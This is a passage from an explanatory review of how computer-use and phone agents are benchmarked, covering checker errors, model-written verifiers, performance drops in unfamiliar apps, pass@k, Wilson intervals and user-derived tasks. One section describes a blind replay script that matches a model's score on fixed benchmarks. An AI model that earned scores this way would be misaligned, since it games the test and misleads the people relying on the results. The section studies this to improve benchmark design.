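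OpenApps has only fifteen simple tasks, such as adding an item to a to-do list, and uses apps that its developers wrote. Larger benchmarks can run similar checks if they have access to the data. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) compares the final database with a target state in 507 business cases, and its checks can detect duplicate records and changes to unrelated ones. The agent can work in any order and recover from a failed step.

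*LegacyWorld* (2026) applies the idea to older Windows programs that agents operate through the screen. When an agent adds a patient to a dental practice's records, the checker compares copies of the database from before and after the run and accepts only the intended changes. This is a goal-level check as defined in the first section, but it covers only the files and records that the benchmark monitors, so it could miss an email sent from another program.

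A full comparison can also reject good work. Timestamps and record numbers differ between runs, so the comparison has to ignore them. Many requests have more than one acceptable result. One OpenApps task is to create a calendar entry for a team lunch at noon, and a user would be equally happy with "Team lunch" or "Lunch with the team". If the target state allows only one of these titles, the checker will reject the other.

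Phones make this harder because their data changes constantly. Messages arrive and apps update without any action by the agent, and opening a document changes the list of recent files. A benchmark could reasonably compare important data exactly, such as contacts, payments and sent messages, and apply looser rules to the rest. Its developers would then have to decide which data users consider important.

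### What both errors do to a score

False rejections lower a score and false acceptances raise it. Let *p* be the share of an agent's runs that truly met the goal without side effects. The scorer passes a share *a* of those good runs, which is its recall, and a share *f* of the bad ones. Then:

score = a × p + f × (1 − p)

Suppose a checker passes 95% of good runs from two agents. Agent A succeeds on 70% of tasks and agent B on 72%, but the checker passes 20% of A's bad runs and only 2% of B's:

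- Agent A scores 0.95 × 0.70 + 0.20 × 0.30 = 72.5%.
- Agent B scores 0.95 × 0.72 + 0.02 × 0.28 = 69.0%.

A scores 3.5 points higher than B, although B is the better agent by 2 points. About one in twelve of A's passes is undeserved, compared with fewer than one in a hundred of B's.

These numbers are invented, but a checker could easily score two agents this differently. The checkers that Abrich tested caught the planted omissions but missed some of the extra changes. An agent that repeats an action whenever it is unsure will tend to leave duplicates, such as a second payment request, which such a checker may pass. If the checker does pass them, this agent would score higher than one that stops too early, because the checker will catch the unfinished work.

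If *a* and *f* are the same for both agents, and the checker passes good runs more often than bad ones, the better agent always scores higher, but by less than its true lead. With *a* at 0.95 and *f* at 0.20, a true lead of 2 points becomes 1.5.

Stronger agents have fewer failed runs for the checker to wrongly accept, so false acceptances affect their scores less. If A and B succeeded on 90% and 92% of tasks and the error rates stayed the same, they would score 87.5% and 87.6%. B would correctly rank above A, but by less than a tenth of a point.

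The two errors can also cancel out. With agent A's error rates, an agent that succeeds on 80% of tasks also scores 80%, because the checker wrongly fails 4% of all runs and wrongly passes another 4%. Fixing only the false rejections would raise the score to 84%, further from the agent's true success rate. This is a risk for benchmarks such as OSWorld-Verified, whose repairs may have removed more false rejections than false acceptances. Estimating *f* requires reviewing each agent's passes as well as its fails, as OSWorld 2.0 does in its audits for undeserved credit.

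### Checkers written by models

Researchers have started asking models to write checkers to save people the work. *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 222 tasks, 28 of them from AppWorld. Each model received the instruction and the environment and had to write a program that decides whether an attempt succeeded. The researchers then ran each program on hidden solutions, some valid and some not.

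Unlike most of the official checkers, which were too lenient, the models' checkers were too strict. They rejected between 79.2% and 96.3% of invalid solutions but accepted only 21.1% to 70.2% of valid ones. They did worst on tasks that depend on the dialogue or the final state of an app, where the average acceptance rate was 27.7%.

GPT-6 Astra had the best overall result, accepting 67.4% of valid solutions and 5.4% of invalid ones. If those rates held for a real agent that succeeded on 70% of tasks, the agent would score about 49%. Nearly all of its passes would be deserved, but the score would understate its success rate by about 21 percentage points.

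Most of the false rejections came from checkers that rejected every solution to their task. For example, the checker for one shopping task used a keyword list to identify three office items. The list left out headphones, so the checker found only two items and failed all nine valid solutions. The models tested their checkers, but often with sample solutions that shared the same mistaken assumption, or without ever getting a correct solution to pass.

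Zhang and colleagues built Veritas to help models write better checkers. One of its rules is that checkers should give stored data priority over conversation. In a τ²-bench task, a bank's agent has to verify a customer's identity. In one run, the customer mentioned her date of birth, but there was no record of the verification. A checker written without the rule relied on that mention and passed the run, while a checker written with the rule failed it.

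On τ²-bench, Veritas's checkers agreed with the official verdicts slightly better than the best competing system's did (kappa of 0.79 against 0.73). But on Terminal-Bench, they accepted only 45% of the reference solutions.

A developer collecting good runs for training may accept a strict checker, since few bad runs get through. But a checker that rejects everything removes its whole task from the training data. Yin and colleagues recommend testing each checker on several valid solutions, including ones its author wouldn't have chosen.

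## Does success in one app show that an agent can meet the goal in another?

Even if a checker scored every run correctly, the success rate would cover only the apps and data in the benchmark. AndroidWorld's calendar tasks run in Simple Calendar Pro. Many people use a different calendar app, and if they read that an agent can add events, they will expect it to do so in theirs.

### One alarm in six clock apps

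In *Same Tasks, Different Apps*, Tran, Koh and colleagues (2026) tested this expectation with AnyAppBench, which extends AndroidWorld. It has 100 task templates in ten categories, such as text messages, maps and contacts. Forty-eight templates keep the intent of an AndroidWorld task, and the other 52 are new. Each template runs in the app or apps that AndroidWorld used for its category and in two to five others, for a total of 520 template-app pairs across 11 original apps and 41 new ones.

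The template fixes the instruction, its details, the starting data, the step limit and the condition for success, so only the app changes. For the instruction to set an alarm for 6:00 PM, the condition is that an alarm exists for that time and is switched on.

Two of the six clock apps save their alarms as data that a checker can read, while the other four only show them on the screen. Tran and colleagues therefore wrote a checker for each pair of template and app, which tests the same condition against what that app stores or displays. An alarm for 6:00 AM should fail in every app, and so should one for 6:00 PM that is switched off. The condition doesn't rule out extra alarms, though, so it covers only part of a goal-level check.

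Different checkers can also make different mistakes. AndroidWorld's timer checker depends on which screen the agent leaves open. If some of the alarm checkers do too, an agent could set the same alarm in two apps and pass in only one. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that their checkers may miss acceptable solutions, and they haven't published an audit of the verdicts.

### Lower scores in new apps

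Eleven agents that received only the instruction succeeded on 38.7% of tasks in the original apps and 27.3% in the new ones, with every app counted equally. This 11.4-point drop has a confidence interval of 9.1 to 14.1 points. Two other systems, which pair a planning model with a separate model that locates buttons, also did worse in new apps.

In one pair of runs, GPT-5.1 had to create a contact and mark it as a favourite. In Google Contacts, the original app, it filled in the details, saved the contact and starred it. In an app called Right Contact, it entered the name and number but didn't finish saving the contact.

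Success rates varied widely across the new apps, with a standard deviation of between 20 and 37 points for a typical agent. The 13 agents averaged about 49% in one new contacts app, Simple Contacts Pro SE, and 14% in another, Connect You. Some new apps were easier than the originals, including both new map apps. In the other nine categories, agents succeeded more often in the original app than they did on average in its replacements.

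With only 11 original apps, a single app can make a large difference to the overall gap. The paper's results count Google Clock as an original app, but its inventory lists Google Clock as new and another app, called Clock, as the original. The agents averaged about 83% in Google Clock and 42% in Clock, so swapping the two would reduce the gap by nearly five points. The published interval doesn't reflect this uncertainty because it comes from resampling combinations of agent, app and task, not whole apps.

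An agent might fail in a new app because it doesn't know what to do, or because it can't find where to do it. To separate these causes, Tran and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro write a short list of sub-goals for each task from the instruction alone. Five agents then attempted the tasks with and without the list. The lists raised success by 3.2 points in five categories and lowered it by 3.5 points in the other five. Where the lists helped, they appeared to help more in the original apps than in the new ones, so they didn't close the gap between the two. This suggests that the agents mostly lacked knowledge of the interface, although a better list might have helped more.

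### Is a new app simply harder?

The fall could mean that agents have learned to use AndroidWorld's apps but can't transfer that skill to others, or that the new apps are harder for anyone to use.

AnyAppBench rules out some versions of the second explanation. The goal and starting data are the same across apps, and Tran and colleagues kept a pair only if a person could finish the task using the agent's six basic actions, such as tapping, swiping and typing. They also chose all the apps before testing any agent, so they couldn't have picked apps because agents failed in them.

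But the human check establishes only that the task is possible, not how long people took or how often they went wrong. The step limit comes from the template, so an agent has less room for error in an app that puts a setting three menus deep. Tran and colleagues also dropped apps that were too similar to ones they already had. This adds variety, but it probably makes the new apps harder to adapt to than a random selection would be. Nobody outside the companies knows which apps most of the agents saw in training.

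The 13 agents lost an average of 13.3 points on the task templates taken from AndroidWorld and 13.8 points on the newly written ones. If they had memorised AndroidWorld's tasks, their success should have fallen further on those templates than on the new ones. Familiarity with particular tasks is therefore unlikely to explain most of the gap, which leaves familiarity with the apps and the difficulty of the apps as possible explanations.

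One agent's results do fit the memorisation explanation. UI Voyager-4B's score fell by 25.3 points from 53.9% on AndroidWorld's tasks, but by only 4.1 points from 23.2% on the new ones. However, the lower starting score on the new tasks left less room for a drop.

A cleaner test is to keep the same app and change only its appearance or content. Ullrich and colleagues did this with OpenApps, using variations such as a dark theme, an ornate font, German text and misleading descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4's success rate at sending a message ranged from 20% to 75% across versions, and the average success rate of Kimi-VL-3B, a small model, ranged from 4% to 63%. The apps worked the same way in every version, so longer menus can't explain these differences. However, German text and misleading descriptions can make a task harder for people too.

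More recent models seem less sensitive to appearance. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) made cosmetic changes to OSWorld's desktop in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 70.2% to 67.5% and an agent based on GPT-5 from 57.6% to 56.1%, while Kimi 2.5 improved slightly. One of the three runs behind each score for the changed desktop used the ordinary one, so the true effects may be somewhat larger, but they are still small compared with Gemini 3.1 Pro's 29-point loss on AndroidWorld's tasks in new apps. Unfamiliar layouts and longer routes probably affect a strong agent more than colours do.

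An agent may fail in Connect You because the app is unfamiliar or because it is hard to use. The reason matters little to a user whose contacts are in that app. It matters more to a developer, since training on a wider range of apps should help with unfamiliarity but may not solve difficulty. Timing people on each pair would help distinguish the two causes.

### A script that never sees the screen

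A fixed benchmark starts each task from the same screen with the same data every time. D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues at Meta (2026) showed how far an agent can get by exploiting this in *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*. They ran a leading model on a benchmark, saved the actions from one successful run of each task, and wrote a script of about one megabyte that repeats those actions without looking at the screen.

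The source model was Claude Opus 4.6 on OSWorld and DigiWorld, and Gemini 3 Pro on MobileWorld. The MobileWorld test covered only 96 of the benchmark's 201 tasks.

| Benchmark | Source model | Replay script |
|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 70.6% | 71.1% |
| MobileWorld | 32.7% | 41.5% |
| DigiWorld | 45.7% | 6.9% |

D'Oro and colleagues write that the script outperforms the models. On OSWorld the difference is fewer than two tasks, so it would be fairer to say that the script matches the model, which is still striking for a blind script. Newer models on Yutori's leaderboard score well above the source model, and a script made from their successful runs should score about as well as they do.

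The script did badly on DigiWorld, the researchers' own benchmark, because the data, appearance and starting screen change between runs. It still passed a few tasks, such as logging out, where the button is always in the same place.

Claude Opus 4.6 did look at the screen in the runs that supplied the recordings, and none of this shows that it memorised OSWorld. But OSWorld would give the same score to an agent that had learned the right clicks, perhaps because similar runs were in its training data, even though that agent would be useless on another computer.

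### At least once, or every time

The replay script also shows what is wrong with a common measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a task succeeds. If an agent succeeds on a task with probability *p*, then:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

The benchmark's figure is the average over its tasks.

Suppose a benchmark has two tasks, and an agent succeeds 50% of the time on the first and 20% of the time on the second. Its average success rate on a single attempt is 35%. With three attempts, its chance of at least one success is 87.5% on the first task (1 − 0.5³) and 48.8% on the second (1 − 0.8³). Its pass@3 is the average of these two chances, about 68%.

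A replay script built from those three attempts has a recording for a task only if at least one attempt succeeded. On a fully fixed benchmark, replaying a successful recording always works, so the script's expected score is also 68%. With enough attempts, the script would approach a perfect score on every task the agent can ever do.

OpenAI researchers introduced pass@k for code, where a programmer can generate several versions, test them all and keep one that works. An agent's failed attempts are harder to discard. If it texts the wrong Jane on the first attempt and the right one on the second, pass@2 counts a success, but the user still has to explain the first text to the wrong Jane.

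A stricter measure, pass^k, is the chance that all *k* attempts succeed. If an agent passes a task in 8 of 10 runs, the chance that three runs picked at random from those ten all passed is 56/120, or about 47%. The estimate of pass@3, the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeds, is 100%, because only two of the ten runs failed.

The gap between succeeding once and succeeding every time can be just as wide on a real benchmark. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues ran an agent based on GPT-5 ten times on each OSWorld task. It succeeded at least once on about 78% of the tasks and every time on about 36%. The second figure is more useful for judging an agent that will be given the same job every day.

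### DigiWorld's five principles

D'Oro and colleagues propose five principles for benchmarks, which they abbreviate as PRISM:

- Privileged verification: the checker reads the app's internal data wherever possible, so that it doesn't have to rely on screenshots or a judge.
- Realistic environments: the apps look and behave like ones that people use.
- Integrity-checked configurations: a program confirms that every version of a task is possible, makes sense with the app's data and isn't already complete at the start.
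- Sandboxed execution: nothing depends on outside services, and every run can start from an exact, known state.
- Multifactorial variability: several things change independently, including the data and the appearance.

DigiWorld varies tasks in 15 Android apps that its team built for the purpose, including a bank, a shop and a taxi service. When the task is to send money, for example, the benchmark can change the amount and the recipient, fill the contact list with 3 people or 50, switch to a dark theme, or start on the settings page. Each app has about ten sets of data, ten themes and ten starting screens. Across 387 task templates, this gives more than 3.2 million valid combinations.

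There are too many combinations to check by hand, so software checks them. For a payment, it confirms that the account holds enough money and that the recipient exists. It also runs the checker before the agent starts and discards any combination that already passes. This would remove cases like AndroidWorld's Bluetooth task when the setting is already correct.

D'Oro and colleagues compared ten other benchmarks with the five principles, and none met them all. They gave AndroidWorld partial credit for variation because it changes names and dates but not the app's appearance or background data. OSWorld got none because its tasks are fixed. They rated their own benchmark, DigiWorld, as meeting every principle, but they also wrote the principles. DigiWorld's apps are imitations, so an agent that can use ten versions of its banking app may still struggle with a real one.

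The principles don't guarantee that a checker tests the right thing. AI Engineer's *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026), an account of a talk by D'Oro, shows the design in a short payment checker. The checker passes a run if any new payment has the right amount and recipient, so an agent that paid twice would pass. The code is only an illustration, but it has the same gap that Abrich found in AppWorld's dinner task.

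Varying one thing at a time also shows which changes affect an agent's success. Claude Opus 4.6's success rate on a task rose or fell by an average of 16 percentage points when only the theme changed, and by 14 points when only the starting screen changed. Some of that difference is probably ordinary variation between runs.

### How uncertain is a score?

The usual formula for a 95% confidence interval is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where *p* is the observed success rate and *n* is the number of runs. If an agent succeeds in all three attempts at a task, the formula gives 100% ± 0, which wrongly implies that three runs are enough to be certain of the agent's success rate.

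D'Oro and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, which avoids this. With *z* = 1.96, its centre and half-width are:

centre = (p + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n)

half-width = z / (1 + z²/n) × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)

For three successes in three runs, the Wilson interval has a centre of 0.72 and a half-width of 0.28, so it runs from about 44% to 100%. The agent could be close to perfect or fail more than half the time. In simulations with three runs per task, the textbook interval contained the true success rate only 25% of the time, while the Wilson interval did so about 95% of the time.

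A benchmark's overall score needs another method, because its runs aren't independent. An agent that can't find the search button in a shopping app will fail every task that needs it. D'Oro and colleagues first average the results within each app and then average the apps, so that an app with many tasks doesn't dominate. To estimate the uncertainty, they use a hierarchical bootstrap:

1. Within each app, draw tasks at random from the ones tested, allowing repeats, until there are as many as before.
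2. For each task drawn, do the same with the data, themes and other variations.
3. For each resulting combination, do the same with the runs.
4. Recalculate the overall score.
5. Repeat the whole process 1,000 times and take the range that holds the middle 95% of the scores.

Resampling only some of the levels makes the interval far too narrow. In a simulation, intervals calculated by resampling only the runs contained the true score 17% of the time. Also resampling the variations raised this to 56%, and adding the tasks raised it to 95%. When all three levels were resampled on DigiWorld, the intervals for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro overlapped, and D'Oro and colleagues treat the difference as too small to mean anything.

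This method does not resample the apps. D'Oro and colleagues treat the 15 apps as a fixed, hand-picked set, which is reasonable for comparing agents on DigiWorld. But the interval therefore estimates how an agent would do on similar tasks in those 15 apps, not in other apps. AnyAppBench's results suggest that moving to another app can change the score a great deal, so the uncertainty for a user with a different app is much larger than the published error bars.

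### The same request on different people's phones

Two people using the same app may also see different screens. One person's Spotify might open on jazz playlists and another's on podcasts. *Can Agents Work for Everyone?* (Park, Shim and Gong, 2026) tested whether agents can carry out the same request for both users.

The researchers used written profiles of people's interests to invent content for ten simulated users, then loaded it into simulated versions of ten apps, including Reddit, Spotify and WeChat. Each user had 120 tasks. In half of them, the agent had to find the same item for every user, such as a particular post. In the other half, the item came from the user's own content.

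Six agents succeeded on 50.0% of the tasks on average. The average for each user ranged from 43.8% to 53.1%, a gap of 9.31 points. Some of that gap could be due to chance. Each user's average comes from 720 runs, and if those runs were independent coin flips, the highest and lowest averages among ten users would typically differ by five to six points.

More worryingly, only 16.7% to 25.8% of whole tasks, depending on the agent, succeeded for all ten users. An agent that treated every user alike could have scored near 50%. The agents also rank differently on the two measures. AutoGLM-Phone had the highest average, at 53.7% against MAI-UI's 53.4%, but MAI-UI completed 25.8% of the tasks for all ten users and AutoGLM-Phone only 21.7%.

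Many failures came from choosing the wrong item. In one run, the agent had to find a particular Reddit post further down the page, but it opened one with a similar title instead of scrolling. In another, the right video was already on the screen, but the agent chose a different one. A check that only confirmed a video had opened would have counted the second run as a success.

Park and colleagues attribute much of the difficulty to personal content. Agents completed about 12 percentage points fewer of the steps they reached on screens that differed between users than on screens that were the same for everyone. But the steps also differed in difficulty, since picking one item from a long list is harder than tapping a menu button that never moves. The lists were also in a different order for each user, so some agents may have failed only because they had to scroll further. The study tested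 only fairly small open models, and larger ones might be more consistent.

Park and colleagues also tested the agents on recordings from 83 people's real phones and found weaker evidence of the same pattern. The agents matched the user's actions about 5 points less often on screens with text unique to that user. The tasks differed from person to person, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of personal content.

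Training can raise an agent's average success rate without making it more consistent across users. When Park and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B on successful demonstrations, its average success rate rose from 47.5% to 55.1%, but the share of tasks it completed for all ten users fell from 22.5% to 20.0%. They then rewarded it for completing the steps that had worked on one simulated user's phone and failed on another's. Its average rose to 64.5%, and the share of tasks it completed for all ten users rose to 27.5%. The ten test users weren't part of the training, but the researchers chose the training tasks using earlier results from those users, so the gain may be smaller for new users.

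## What changes when tasks come from users' needs instead of app features?

The tests in the previous section tried agents on new apps, screens and data, but benchmark designers still chose the tasks. Those tasks may poorly reflect what people want from an agent.

### Two ways to write a task

*MobileBench-OL* (2026) takes a bottom-up approach, writing 1,080 tasks to suit its 80 apps and labeling each by "functional point". For example, searching for Pokemon on the video site Bilibili tests the search function. Another task is just to open the scan function of the news app Toutiao. This approach lets designers see which functions they haven't covered, and most tasks end in a state that a program can check. But people open a scanner to scan something, and a benchmark made of such tasks may not test whether an agent can do that.

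Designers who work top-down start from what people want, and some use data to find this out. *CRAFT-GUI* (2025) derives its test cases from logs of people using services such as food delivery and medical appointments, and Sui and colleagues include more tasks for the apps that people use most. These methods make the mix of tasks more realistic, but each task may still be a plain instruction to operate one app.

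Gong and colleagues' VenusBench-Mobile (February 2026) goes further by also varying the kind of help a user wants. It has 149 handwritten tasks across nine of its ten categories. The tenth, stability, adds 80 variants, four for each of 20 tasks.

The table gives an example from each of the nine categories. The best system paired Gemini 3 Pro, which chose each action, with UI-Venus-72B, which found where on the screen to perform it. The task counts follow from the published percentages.

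| Category | Example | Passes by the best system | Average of nine systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with an app | Explain how to unpack files with ZipXtract | 12 of 22 | 25.3% |
| Conflicts | Delete "all 3 notes" in a folder that holds four | 1 of 22 | 5.1% |
| Vague requests | Unpack a zip file, with no app named | 9 of 16 | 23.6% |
| Several rounds | Create a note, then change its title | 2 of 10 | 2.2% |
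| Changing screens | Sort text messages by a rule as they arrive | 0 of 10 | 3.3% |
| Drawing and editing | Circle the banana in a picture | 1 of 9 | 4.9% |
| Hard browsing | Find the cheapest Americano in screenshots of a delivery app | 14 of 34 | 12.4% |
| Interruptions | Finish an AndroidWorld task despite an incoming call | 12 of 16 | 31.9% |
| Searches with many conditions | Find an app with a blue icon and no search bar | 4 of 10 | 14.4% |

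Some of these tasks resemble real requests. In one, the user complains that the screen is too dark to see anything, and the agent has to infer that it should raise the brightness. Others are closer to puzzles that few people would need solved, such as finding which app has four exclamation-mark buttons in its settings or making a rectangle whose corners all touch a circle. Gong and colleagues chose the categories themselves and cite no survey or usage data to support them.

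The benchmark's choice of apps is also narrow, like AndroidWorld's. Twenty of the 27 apps come from AndroidWorld, and the other seven are open-source too, so the benchmark has no requests for a taxi or a bank transfer.

### What the scores show

The best system completed 36.9% of the 149 tasks. GPT-5.1, also paired with UI-Venus-72B, completed 26.9%, and the other seven systems each completed 15.4% or less.

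Gong and colleagues report average success rates of 4.0% for conflicts and 2.5% for changing screens. Those figures match the results of the eight systems other than MAI-UI-8B, which did best on conflicts. The averages in the table include MAI-UI-8B and are slightly higher. With or without that system, agents almost always failed in these categories. On changing screens, the nine systems passed three of 90 attempts.

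In a conflict task, such as a request to delete three notes when there are four, the agent should stop and explain the problem. It passes only if its written answer matches the main facts of a prepared explanation. An agent that stops without explaining why therefore gets the same zero as one that deletes all four notes, though the user would much prefer the first.

To measure stability, Gong and colleagues repeated each task with the instruction in Chinese, with the instruction reworded in English, with the phone in a dark theme, and on a tablet held sideways. The best system passed the original and all four variations for only 15% of the tasks. They describe this as "near-zero success under environment variations", which is too strong. The system passed 35% of the original tasks and between 25% and 35% of each altered set, so no single change lowered its pass rate by more than 10 percentage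 points.

The agent solved seven of the 20 original tasks, and it still solved three of those seven under every change. Ordinary variation between runs could account for much of the loss. If an agent succeeds at a task 80% of the time whatever the theme or wording, it will pass four more runs only 41% of the time (0.8^4). Running each unchanged task five times would have shown how much of the loss came from the changes.

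GPT-5.1's pass rate varied more. It passed 40% of the original tasks, but 15% with Chinese instructions and 20% on the tablet, a difference of five and four tasks respectively.

### Do users' needs explain the drop?

Gong and colleagues report that agents scored about 50 points lower on VenusBench-Mobile than on AndroidWorld. They take this as evidence that strong results on app-centred benchmarks may not carry over to real use. But the new benchmark changes several things at once. Some of its tasks, such as drawing a circle accurately or comparing prices across a folder of screenshots, would be difficult whether they came from users' needs or app features.

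The category scores help separate these causes. In four categories (help with an app, conflicts, vague requests and several rounds), the request itself differs from a standard benchmark instruction. The best system passed 24 of these 70 tasks, or 34%. In the other five, which mostly add harder skills or disturbances, it passed 31 of 79, or 39%. If the drop came mainly from drawing and browsing, the system should have done much better on the first group.

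Results varied within the first group, though. The system passed 21 of the 38 tasks that involved vague requests or help with an app, but only three of the 32 that involved conflicts or several rounds. It could often work out what a user meant, but it rarely coped when it had to push back on a request or adapt to a new one. This weakness is more specific than a failure to serve users' needs, so a developer could work on it directly.

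The interruption tasks are a rough control, because they are AndroidWorld tasks with a phone call, a crash or a similar disturbance added. The best system passed 75% of these 16 tasks. The Wilson interval is wide, from about 51% to 90%, but even its lower end is well above the system's 32% on the rest of the benchmark. So neither the switch to this benchmark's software nor the interruptions can explain most of the drop. The system passed 56% of the 16 tasks with vague requests, three fewer than with interruptions, but that difference is too small to show that vagueness lowered the score.

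A direct test would use the same checker to score two versions of each task, one worded in AndroidWorld's style and one as a user might put it. The reworded instructions in the stability set come closest to this, but they keep all the details of the originals. With the new wording, the best system completed two fewer of the 20 tasks, and MAI-UI-8B completed one more.

The scoring differs between the benchmarks too. Programs score 59 of the 149 tasks by inspecting the phone's state, and a model judge scores the other 90. The judge, Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, is also one of the nine systems under test, and Gong and colleagues don't report how often its scores match human judgments.

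The judge's instructions could lead it to pass incomplete answers and fail correct ones. For questions about how to use an app, an answer can pass if it covers most of the expected steps, so a user might follow an approved explanation and get stuck at a missing step. For browsing tasks, the judge must reject any answer with content beyond the expected one, so an agent that named the right app and added a useful remark about it could fail.

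### Newer agents

Later models do considerably better. The *UI-Venus-1.5 Technical Report* (February 2026) reports a score of 21.5% on VenusBench-Mobile for its largest model. The *UI-Venus-2 Technical Report* (September 2026) reports 48.7% for a 27-billion-parameter successor. The same two models scored 77.6% and 84.0% on AndroidWorld, so the gap between the benchmarks shrank from 56 points to 35, partly because little room was left to improve on AndroidWorld.

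Ant Group's Venus Team made both the models and the benchmark. Even without training on the benchmark's tasks, the team knew which kinds of requests to prepare for, so the gain may overstate how much better the new model serves ordinary users. General-purpose models improved less. In the same report, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 36.5%, Kimi K2.6 31.2% and Seed 2.0 Pro 20.1%. The comparison leaves out the strongest general models of late 2026.

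Those three models rank in the opposite order on MobileWorld, which tests long tasks that often span several apps. Seed 2.0 Pro leads with 63.2%, followed by Kimi K2.6 with 55.6% and Claude Opus 4.6 with 44.5%. A company's choice of agent would depend on which set of tasks it trusted. Some of the scores came from different test set-ups, but that seems unlikely to explain a reversal this large.

Agents' scores can also fall steeply from AndroidWorld to benchmarks that don't start from users' needs. An agent described in *HyMobileAgent* (2026) scored 82.6% on AndroidWorld but 42.0% on tasks in Chinese apps on physical phones. Changing the apps, language and device may be enough to cause a 40-point drop.

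### What eight blind users asked for

Another way to learn what users need is to give them an agent and record their requests. Kodandaram, Reddy and colleagues (2026) did this with eight blind people for three weeks in *Are We There Yet?*. The participants used OLLA, a Windows program in which GPT-5 controlled the computer. OLLA let them give the agent commands and follow its progress through a screen reader, which reads the screen aloud or sends it to a braille display.

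The participants gave 1,258 commands in 12 desktop applications. Four annotators worked through the tasks themselves and then labelled each run:

- 52.5% were successes.
- 34.3% were partial completions, in which the agent did at least one required step.
- 13.2% were failures, with no useful progress or a wrong result.

In the tasks it partially completed, GPT-5 finished an average of 68.3% of the required steps. This partial progress may be worth little to the user. In one run, the agent had to save a document as a PDF. It chose the format but never pressed the final Save button, so no PDF was created.

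The researchers also ran the same commands with four other models, whose success rates ranged from 37.9% to 48.5%. GPT-5's published confidence interval of 49.8% to 55.3% is too narrow because it was calculated as if the commands were independent, when they came from only eight people who often repeated a request with different details. The labels are the annotators' judgments, which may not always match what the participants thought of the result.

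These requests look surprisingly like benchmark tasks. Participants asked the agent to insert a table, change a font or calculate the average of some cells. About a quarter of the commands involved editing documents, and another 17% involved spreadsheets. People ask agents to use specific app features, often because they have already planned the larger job and want help with one step. A benchmark made of such tasks may therefore be realistic, at least for desktop work.

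GPT-5's success rate on these real commands was also close to the 57.6% that a GPT-5-based agent scored on OSWorld in the reliability tests described above. The operating systems, agent software and tasks all differ, so the similarity may be a coincidence. Still, these results show no sign of a 50-point drop when real people choose the tasks.

The requests aren't a neutral sample of what users need. Kodandaram and colleagues encouraged participants to give at least ten commands a day, and participants averaged about seven and a half, so they may have given some commands just to try out the agent. Some participants avoided banking, passwords and personal documents. Others stopped trying a type of task after the agent had failed at similar ones, which would have raised the success rate. The study also left out web applications, and blind people's requests may differ from those of sighted users.

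In interviews, participants described needs that a success rate doesn't capture. One said, "I may not want it to do the whole task for me." Participants wanted the agent to describe an unfamiliar window, find a hidden control or explain what had just changed, and some wanted to learn the steps so they could do the job themselves next time. This supports Gong and colleagues' decision to include help with an app as a category. A checker that looks for a finished document would fail an agent that explained the next step and let the user take it, even if the user had asked for that.

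### Rebuilding apps that nobody can inspect

Many everyday needs involve commercial apps, whose records are stored on a company's servers. AndroidDaily tests agents in the real apps and relies on a judge to score them. *AppSim-Bench* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead provides working copies of 17 apps, including WeChat, Amazon, Spotify and Uber Eats, with data that a program can read.

Fifteen volunteers gave examples of what they do on their phones, such as messaging a friend or buying something online. The researchers based 557 tasks on these examples but edited the instructions to remove ambiguity, which is part of what makes real requests difficult.

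To build a copy of an app, developers list the data and pages that the tasks need. A coding agent writes a first version, and people test and correct it. The ten pages of the Uber Eats copy took 23 rounds of correction in less than two and a half hours. For tasks that change something, such as placing an order, the benchmark uses a state check, which covers only the fields chosen for the task and so could miss side effects.

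The best of 19 agents, Claude Opus 4.7, completed 50.3% of the tasks, and all 19 failed the same 28.5%. One of those tasks was to add up the prices of the three most expensive items in a long Amazon shopping cart. All the totals agents reported were too low, probably because the agents stopped scrolling before the end of the list.

Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their copies have no personalised recommendations, adverts or live feeds, that pages don't load slowly or fail, and that accounts don't hold years of old messages and orders. The copies also omit functions that no task needs. An agent that opens one of these areas sees a notice that the page is under development, a warning it wouldn't get in a real app.

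That notice could help a lost agent turn back. To see how much it mattered, the researchers reviewed 654 runs by three agents in six apps. In 28 runs (4.28%), the agent reached a notice and still completed the task. This is a share of all runs, although the researchers describe it as at most 4.28% of measured success. Based on the published scores, about 244 runs succeeded, so the notice appeared in roughly 11% of the successes. For GPT-5 in Uber Eats, it appeared in seven out of ten. Some of these agents would have recovered anyway, but the effect could be large for a particular agent and app.

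The copied apps look fairly convincing. Seven people compared matching screenshots from real and copied apps and couldn't decide which was real in 46.3% of 510 judgments. When they did choose, they picked the real app 81% of the time, so some differences were visible. These differences may not matter much for testing, since an agent can read a menu whether or not it looks authentic.

The events missing from a copy of an app probably matter more. In the real Uber Eats, a restaurant can close or a dish can sell out while the agent is ordering, and a good assistant would then offer the user another choice. The agent never has to do this in a copy unless the developers build such a problem into the task.

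## How is an agent scored when the instruction leaves something out?

Real requests often leave details out, but most benchmarks have no user to reply when an agent asks a question, such as whether another dish will do when one sells out. Their designers instead write complete instructions, as in AndroidWorld's text-message task, because a checker needs a fixed target.

### Where the missing details are

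Suppose a user says, "Order my usual lunch to the office." The agent has to fill in at least three details:

- The food app already stores the office address, so the agent can look it up.
- No app labels a dish as "usual", but the agent can infer it from past orders.
- The delivery time depends on when a visitor leaves today. Only the user knows that, so the agent has to ask.

A good assistant would ask only about the time. An agent that asked about all three details would also get the order right, but it would leave the user with most of the work. An agent that asked nothing might pick the right time by luck, in which case a check of the finished order would pass all three agents.

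In some benchmarks, the instruction leaves out only details that the phone holds. *MemU-Bench* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) sets 118 vague tasks, such as "modify the meeting time", whose missing details are in hundreds of steps of earlier phone use. The agent can search the apps or consult notes it made from a record of that use. The main score multiplies each success by the ratio of a person's steps to the agent's, so a long search lowers the score. GPT-5.5 completed 23.7% of the tasks without the record and 73.7% with notes organised by app. An agent can also resolve many of VenusBench-Mobile's vague requests from the phone, for example by finding the app that unpacks zip files.

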